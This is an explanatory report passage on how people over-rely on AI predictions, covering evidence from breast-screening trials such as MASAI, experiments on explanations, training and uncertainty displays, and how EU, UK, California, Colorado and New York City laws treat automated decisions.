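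Explanations reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies with 731 participants, and *AI Watchdog* reports that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. If the explanation for rejecting a loan application is that the applicant reported no income, a loan officer can check the file. If the explanation is instead a list of weights for 20 factors, the officer would have to reassess the whole application to know whether the weights make sense, and may simply accept them.

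Whether an explanation helps also depends on its form. Lumbroso cites work by Chen and colleagues in which showing how much each factor contributed to a prediction did not help, but showing similar past cases improved decisions. For language models, Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency in the explanation.

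Professional experience does not necessarily protect people from being persuaded by wrong AI advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online participants on decisions about teaching. Written reasoning from the AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect. Tutors were generally less likely than online participants to follow wrong suggestions, but not when the AI gave only written reasoning.

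An organisation can require people to engage with an explanation instead of just reading it. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and made decisions more accurate. Guided reflection takes longer than reading a paragraph beside a score. Because the experiment combined it with explanations, the result is not evidence that explanations would have worked alone.

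### Showing uncertainty and withholding advice

Displaying a model's confidence should help people decide when to check its output more carefully. *First Impressions* cites one experiment in which displaying confidence made people's trust match the model's accuracy more closely. For language models, *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that users are less likely to follow wrong answers that contain phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", though the effect depends on the wording. But in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who saw a warning when the AI was uncertain did no better than those who saw only an explanation. Displaying confidence takes little effort, but it can mislead people if the model is overconfident.

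A stronger measure is abstention, in which the system leaves some cases to people without giving advice. This could have helped the radiologists described in the previous section, whose estimates got worse when they saw uncertain AI predictions. But abstention's effect also depends on how people treat the advice they still receive.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked people to make personal finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise selectively, but chose at random which decisions to leave without advice. The advice was equally good in both groups. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less.

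The self-described experts who received advice every time also accepted less of it as the experiment went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with the experts' own judgement, which abstention reduced. Because the advice was always sound, the experiment provides evidence about under-reliance but can't show whether abstention helps people reject wrong advice.

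Staff must also be able to tell an abstention from a negative result. Some of the British breast-screening readers described in the previous section seem to have taken the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. When a system leaves a difficult scan to the radiologist, the screen should show this, or the radiologist may assume that the system found nothing wrong.

### Limits on workload

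Too many recommendations can make people stop considering any of them. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a field study in which radiologists in two of three hospital departments found an AI's output so demanding to assess that they ignored it. Other research found that receiving many alerts made clinicians less likely to accept them.

An employer can base a reviewer's daily caseload limit on the time a proper review takes. If a loan officer needs six minutes to check an application and has six hours a day to do it, the limit is 60 applications. If the bank sends 180, the officer has two minutes for each and will probably approve most of the model's decisions without checking them. The bank could hire two more officers or select the 60 applications on which a review is most likely to help. The second option is cheaper, but nobody will catch the model's errors in the other 120, so the bank needs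 evidence that the model is reliable on them.

### Dividing the work

A second opinion is most valuable when it is independent. If a radiologist and a model each miss 20% of cancers, and their errors are unrelated, together they will miss only 4%. If the radiologist looks at the model's answer first and always agrees with it, together they will miss 20%, the same as the model alone.

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast-screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram the AI scored high enough went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. The AI could also replace one of the two radiologists without a meaningful loss in detection, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening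 Mammography*. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists in the AI-STREAM study found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it.

### The MASAI trial

MASAI, the large Swedish trial mentioned in the previous section, enrolled women at four screening sites between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to one of two procedures for reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

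The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the system could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. The researchers restricted the marks to these scores to avoid distracting the radiologists and causing false alarms. They also told the radiologists to call women in the highest 1% of risk back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

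In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they deliberately departed from independent reading by showing radiologists the scores, to use the bias this would cause. They expected a high score to make radiologists more careful about missing cancer and a low score to make them less likely to raise a false alarm.

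The interim analysis of about 80,000 women shows why it made sense to concentrate effort on the highest scores. The 7% of women in the AI group who scored 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. Among those who scored 1 to 7, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms for each cancer they found. Radiologists also used their own judgment, recalling 189 of the 490 women in the system's highest-risk category. Of those recalled, 136 had cancer.

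*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-supported screening found 338 cancers in the full trial, compared with 262 for standard screening. False alarms did not increase significantly, and workload fell 44% because one radiologist read most of the mammograms instead of two.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result but before the next screening or within two years. If radiologists were relying too much on low scores, these cancers should have become more common. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

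| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* emphasises that AI screening had 12% fewer interval cancers. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. This is good evidence that halving the number of readings for most women did not cause many more missed cancers.

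Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Radiologists might have found some at the next screening, in which case earlier diagnosis could help. Others might never have harmed the patient. There was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. However, only later screening rounds can show how much the women benefited.

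The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot separate the effects of the scores, the marks and the reduced number of readings. One centre read all the mammograms, using one type of machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could come to over-rely on the AI once they believe it is safe.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of the software gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. But both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rules, more than half of the women with these cancers would still have had only one radiologist read their mammogram.

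Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in breast screening, although The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that a full analysis of the costs is still under way. A British trial that will include nearly 700,000 women has started recruiting. It will test whether one specialist with AI can read most mammograms that now require two specialists, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

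### Overrides in breast screening

When a model replaces one of two readers, someone has to resolve its disagreements with the remaining reader. Warren, Venton and colleagues studied this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), using past mammograms from two British centres. The team, which included Google employees, replaced the original second reader's decisions with those of a Google AI system. Pairs of readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The final analysis included 45,602 women, whose later diagnoses were known.

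Arbitration removed about 3,900 false alarms raised by the first reader or the AI. It also dismissed about 117 cases in which the woman had cancer or later developed it, or about one for every 33 false alarms removed. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary recalls are acceptable to catch one cancer earlier.

The AI correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbitrators then cleared. Standard screening had also missed 80 of these cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings or at the next round. The arbitrators had reason to doubt some of the recalls, because the AI had not marked the cancer correctly in 36 of the 84 cases where its location was known. But they also cleared 24 women for whom the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else.

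After arbitration, one reader with AI was about as accurate as two human readers. This approach needed half as many initial readings, but arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would still fall by 36% and 44% respectively, assuming each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. A hospital that planned its staffing from the initial readings alone would have too few people to arbitrate.

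Individual reviewers cannot easily see patterns like these, so Gaube and colleagues recommend a separate layer of "systemic" oversight, in which people examine results across many cases and can change the model or how staff use it. In breast screening, they could check whether women whom arbitrators cleared despite the AI's advice were later diagnosed with cancer, and use the findings to decide when a recall needs a further opinion.

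### Test cases with known answers

Many organisations wait years to learn whether an override was right, and some never find out. They can measure sooner how well staff judge the model's outputs by adding cases with known answers to the ordinary queue, some with correct outputs and some with deliberate errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* proposes such an exercise to test whether people notice an AI's mistakes.

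A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch also needs correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The test also has to be large enough. If reviewers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 26% to 54%. That estimate may be precise enough to identify a serious problem in a department, but not to rank individual staff who have each seen only a few test cases.

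Test cases take time away from real ones, and the organisation must ensure that no planted error affects a real patient or applicant. It must also keep the planted errors rare and realistic. If reviewers normally see one error in 20 cases and the test raises that to one in four, they may become more suspicious and catch errors they would ordinarily miss. Telling reviewers the right answer after each test case can give them the feedback that helped people in earlier experiments tell good advisers from bad ones, but it also reveals which cases were tests.

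## What do training, guidance and disclosure achieve?

Changing how staff work with a model usually takes time on every case. Teaching them about its weaknesses, telling them how uncertain a prediction is, or publishing facts about the model so that outsiders can object takes less time. Organisations often judge these efforts by how many people took a course or how many documents they published, but neither number measures whether anyone made better decisions.

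### Training and warnings

In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues asked people to run a simulated flight with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants who had been taught about automation bias were less likely to follow a wrong instruction that their other instruments contradicted. But they were just as likely as the others to miss a problem that the aid had failed to flag. The training probably helped people question the aid's instructions, but they had no instruction to question when the aid missed a problem. Working in pairs did not reduce either kind of error.

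Letting people experience a system's mistakes may work better than describing them. In a 2008 experiment by Elin Bahner and colleagues, 24 people learned to run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough.

Longer courses do not remove the problem either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues reported a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. The researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

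A course can also teach people about AI in general without making them feel better able to resist its persuasion. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who role-played training a language model scored 55.2 on an AI literacy scale, against 51.4 for a control group. They scored higher on understanding AI and its data, but not significantly higher on the two items about AI persuasion. Ibrahim and colleagues propose giving users simple summaries of how a model is likely to perform, because few people know what a score of 85% on a technical benchmark means for their own work.

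Evidence that training makes a model more useful to doctors is also incomplete. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that language models may help doctors more when the doctors also receive AI literacy training. To measure the training's effect, researchers would have to give the same model to trained and untrained doctors.

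Knowledge of the task itself also seems to protect people. In a small simulation with 20 radiology residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that the odds of automation bias were about 90% lower among those with more radiology training. The cases were written descriptions, not images, and the estimate needs to be tested with more people. In the mammography experiment described earlier, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

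People can also learn to state better probabilities. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1980 that people who made 200 probability judgements and then received detailed feedback became much better calibrated. Ten further sessions added little. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks but not to others, so a radiologist who becomes well calibrated on quiz questions may still be overconfident about scans.

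### The AI literacy duty

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers and deployers to address their staff's understanding of AI. The original wording, in the European Union's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required them to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among employees and others who operate AI systems on their behalf.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, softened this duty. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy". They must still consider their staff's knowledge and experience, the setting in which they use the AI, and the people it affects. The text adds that they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy.

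According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller companies. The law gives public bodies more of the work. The European Commission must publish practical examples of compliance, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations with common objectives. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the decision to keep a duty on companies.

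The change loosens the duty, but less than it may appear to. The old duty already required only best efforts, so a bank did not automatically breach it when one loan officer misunderstood a score. However, the bank had to aim for a "sufficient" level, which at least gave it a reason to consider what its officers needed to know. It can now satisfy the wording more easily with a general course.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that organisations do not need a standard course, an outside certificate or an AI officer. It advises them to keep records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of their duty of care if someone is harmed. It also recommends evaluating whether the training met its objectives. A hospital could test whether doctors reject more wrong predictions after the course and still accept correct ones, but Article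 4 does not require such a test. The Act has separate, more demanding rules for the people who oversee high-risk systems.

### Words and numbers

Guidance about a prediction often comes in words such as "likely", which people interpret very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

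Two well-known standards are meant to give probability terms fixed meanings. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) applies to US intelligence analysts. The other comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments.

| ICD 203 term | Probability | Closest IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |
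| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" under ICD 203 but not under the IPCC scale, so an official who reads both kinds of report has to remember which definition applies. Even a reader who knows the scale may not have enough information to decide. If action is justified above a 10% risk, "very unlikely" in an intelligence report could mean a risk above or below that threshold.

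Most readers do not know what probabilities the IPCC assigns to terms such as "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people reading sentences from IPCC reports took these terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Adding the numerical range to the sentence brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. A later study found the same pattern in 24 countries.

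Readers interpret probability phrases more accurately when the numerical range appears beside the phrase. Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested ICD 203 on 924 people. Participants' interpretations matched the standard 32% of the time without a guide, and 66% of the time when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Showing the ranges in a click-to-open table or a mouse-over note produced no substantial improvement, and a glossary at the back of a report is unlikely to do better.

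In experiments with national security professionals, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2017) found that those given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information than those given probabilities in words. This contradicts a common fear that numbers make decision-makers reckless. But when the professionals estimated the probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. An agency that introduces numerical estimates therefore also needs to check how accurate its analysts are.

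### How weather forecasters became well calibrated

The US weather service began issuing probabilities of rain across the country in 1965. When Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler examined such forecasts in the 1970s, they found the forecasters very well calibrated. Doctors in a 1981 study did far worse. Fewer than one in five of the patients they thought very likely to have pneumonia had it.

Weather forecasters make similar predictions every day and usually learn the result by the next day. Their profession has also scored forecasts for decades; Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the Brier score in 1950. In a Dutch experiment that Murphy and Harald Daan reported in 1984, forecasters overestimated the chances of various kinds of weather during the first year. After seeing their results, they made better-calibrated forecasts in the second year. The experiment had no control group,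 so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

Rain forecasters also avoid several problems that judges and doctors face. Their forecasts don't affect the rain, and they learn whether it rained no matter how people acted on the forecast. A court could give judges monthly scores for the defendants they release, but those scores wouldn't measure mistaken detentions.

Good feedback does not ensure accurate probabilities if a forecaster has other incentives. Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim found in 2008 that The Weather Channel, a commercial broadcaster, overstated small chances of rain. Viewers may mind getting caught in unexpected rain more than carrying an umbrella they don't need. Doctors who fear being blamed for a missed diagnosis may overstate risks for a similar reason. Their estimates then partly reflect the consequences of an error, when they should reflect only how likely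 the illness is.

### New York City's hiring law

Disclosure relies on outsiders to put pressure on an organisation. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies this idea to software that scores or selects job applicants and candidates for promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor examine a tool each year for differences between sexes and between racial and ethnic groups, and publish a summary. They must also tell applicants that they use the tool.

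The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with it, although other discrimination laws apply.

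Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, sent 155 students to look for these disclosures on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The other employers did not necessarily break the law, since some may have used no such tool and some may have sent the notice by email.

Others may have decided that the law did not cover them. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they say their recruiters use the score. Outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot tell a company that is breaking the law from one that is exempt. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

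Employers also have a reason to withhold bad audit results, because publishing them could help someone sue for discrimination. The city fines employers at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while a lawsuit may cost much more. Among the 13 distinct audit reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse ratios may not have published them.

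Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits by November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though not all such software falls under the law. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which made it harder to see whether a tool had improved.

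The published ratios can also be misleading. Many applicants do not state their sex or race, and the audits often exclude these applicants. Suppose the tool in the example above also rejected 25 women who had not stated their sex. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, there could be a large disparity in who gets an interview that the audit does not measure.

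Enforcement was weak as well. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department responsible. That department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

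The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by November 2026 it had a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and was paying closer attention to algorithmic decisions. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but applicants would still have little power to act on them. Employers need not offer human review unless another law requires it, and someone who needs a job may be unable to apply elsewhere. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made no difference.

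### Public registers

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. In February 2024 the UK government announced that central departments would have to use its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which public bodies describe what a tool does, how it affects decisions and what risks it poses. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the public register held only 33 records in January.

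The number of entries in a register does not show how complete it is unless there is an independent count of the tools in use to compare it with. New York City also publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the 2026 list included a record number of tools. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on agencies to declare their own tools. An auditor could check the list against purchasing records and staff interviews. Even a complete register would help a person wrongly flagged for fraud only if they knew which tool was involved and could challenge the result.

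### Programmes for decision-makers

Courses for doctors can correct a common mistake about base rates. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues described one in *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007). They asked 160 gynaecologists about a woman with a positive mammogram. In her group, 1% of women had breast cancer, the test detected 90% of cancers, and it gave a false alarm in 9% of women without cancer. Only 21% chose the right answer, which was about a one in ten chance that she had cancer. Most chose 81% or 90%.

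The course taught the doctors to think in numbers of people. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and nine of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 89 also test positive. So only nine of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer. After the session, 87% of the doctors answered correctly. This is a large improvement from a short lesson, but the test came immediately afterwards, used the same kind of question, and did not measure what the doctors later told their patients.

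There is less evidence about training for officials. A US law passed in 2022 requires AI training for federal staff who buy technology. It calls for the government to measure participation and collect feedback, neither of which would show whether trained staff choose better models. *Helping citizens understand AI*, from data.europa.eu, describes a repository that uses surveys to gather examples of AI literacy programmes. These examples can spread ideas but cannot establish which programmes work. There appears to be no published trial of whether courses on predictive models change how judges, civil servants or legislators use the models.

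Teaching judges can affect their decisions. From 1976 to 1999, hundreds of US federal judges attended a short private course in economics. Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu found that after attending, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulators more often and imposed longer prison sentences. A course on risk scores could also change sentences in ways its organisers did not expect. If the course had too few places for every judge, a court system could choose at random who attends first, then compare how judges who have taken it and those still waiting use the scores, and what happens to the defendants in each group.

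## When does the law count a decision as automated?

Every law on automated decisions, including New York City's hiring law, needs a threshold for how much a prediction must influence a decision before the deployer has duties and the affected person has rights. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado have each set a different threshold.

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. An AI tool ranks the applicants by predicted job performance, and a recruiter looks at the list and interviews the top five. The applicant ranked 38th gets a rejection. A person chose whom to interview, but perhaps nobody read the rejected applicant's application. If the law treats that rejection as automated, the applicant may be entitled to an explanation or a second look.

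### The European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

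Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an employer cannot avoid the article just by having someone click "approve". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the system's output with no real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

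In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated probabilities and that the lender made the decision. Under that interpretation, the applicant might have had no effective rights against either company, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

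The court did not define "strongly", and an agency's duties now depend partly on how its customers use its scores. Suppose two banks buy the same score, and one refuses 98% of applicants below a certain score while the other refuses 55% of them after looking at their income and savings. The score probably counts as a decision for the first bank's applicants but not for the second's. Even a 98% refusal rate is not conclusive, because loan officers may have independently decided to refuse the same applicants.

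People who are subject to an automated decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had actually been used to reach the result. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

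For the applicant in 38th place, such an explanation might be that two more years of experience would have moved the application into the top five. That is more useful than a list of 60 weights, because the applicant can check whether the tool read the dates on the CV correctly.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR, in a separate bill from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. The proposal keeps the word "solely", so it would not change which decisions count as automated. It would make automated decisions easier to justify, because a company could argue that one was necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the change.

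### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their likely performance at work.

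The UK's test is close to the EU's, at least as the European guidelines interpret it, but the EU prohibits solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK generally permits them as long as the organisation tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It still strictly limits decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

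The Act does not define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of involvement qualify. In its guidance on the earlier law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, expected reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

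### California

California's rules on automated decisions are part of its consumer privacy law, and businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

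These rules impose duties only on a business that fails this test. It must tell people before it uses the technology and, on request, explain how the system processed their information, what it produced and how the business used the result. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, an employer need not offer either if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

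Many employers are too small for the rules to apply. The privacy law covers businesses with annual revenue above roughly $28 million, those that process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, and those that earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

### Colorado

Colorado passed an AI Act in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The first version covered any output that assisted a consequential decision and could alter it. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) notes that the replacement also dropped annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and a specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Existing discrimination law still applies.

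The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to consequential decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and education. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, which means the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental and clerical uses do not count.

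Colorado's AI law has no categorical exception for human review, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). The law firm adds that a tool's output will be a real factor in the decision in most cases, since otherwise there would be little reason to use it.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Rule 6.2, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), covers tools that produce a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person. If the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, the law presumes that it materially influenced the outcome. As Staney describes the rule, the presumption applies even if the decision doesn't match the output. An October draft applied it only when the decision-maker saw the output and the decision matched it, according to National Law Review's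 *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026).

Dropping the requirement that the decision match the ranking makes sense if the aim is to detect influence. A recruiter who would have chosen the same five people anyway matches the ranking without having relied on it. Another recruiter might skip the top applicant, who wants too much money, and interview those in second to sixth place. That recruiter has departed from the ranking but has still relied on it to reject the other 394.

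The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who made the decision. Staney lists three kinds of evidence: what else the person looked at, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree. In the recruiter's case, spending four minutes on each of the 400 applications would take almost 27 hours. If the records show that the recruiter spent 40 minutes on all of them, or six seconds each, the employer will struggle to show independent judgement. A dated shortlist that the recruiter made before opening the ranking would be much stronger evidence, if the list did not change afterwards.

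If the law applies, the employer must give notice before using the tool, although a prominent link on the job advertisement is enough. After a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and to explain the applicant's rights. On request, the applicant can also learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. This falls short of the explanation the Court of Justice required in Dun & Bradstreet, because the statute does not require the employer to tell the applicant what would have changed the result.

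The applicant can correct inaccurate personal data but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". If the tool recorded three years of experience instead of eight, the applicant can have the figure corrected but cannot demand a better rank. To change the outcome, the applicant has to ask for a human review.

In Colorado, the reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. They must also know the tool's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output. This review is a remedy that comes after a decision the law already covers, whereas in California, human involvement before a decision can take the decision outside the rules.

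The employer has to provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review (2026), the factors listed in the adopted rules include potential harm to the consumer, cost, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support this with specific evidence. For job applicants, timing may matter more than any of these factors, because the notice can arrive 30 days after the rejection, when someone else may already have the job.

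Several large users of predictions are outside most or all of the law. The law largely exempts hospitals and other health organisations covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers, and it treats many insurers as compliant if they follow separate insurance rules. It lists public benefits as a covered area, but Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports that the Department of Law does not consider state and local governments to be bound by it.

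Enforcement may also be delayed because xAI, which develops the Grok models, has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until 17 December, to ask the court to block the law. Under a court order, the attorney general cannot enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The law could therefore take effect on 1 January with nobody able to enforce it.

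### One ranked list under four laws

The answer for the applicant in 38th place depends largely on what the recruiter did with the applications below the top five.

| | Recruiter opens only the top five applications | Recruiter reads all 400 and makes an independent choice |
|---|---|---|
| **EU** | Probably automated for the other 395 | Probably not automated |
| **UK** | Probably automated for the other 395 | Probably not automated |
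| **California** | Probably covered, if the employer is large enough | Not covered |
| **Colorado** | Covered | Presumed covered, but the employer can rebut this |

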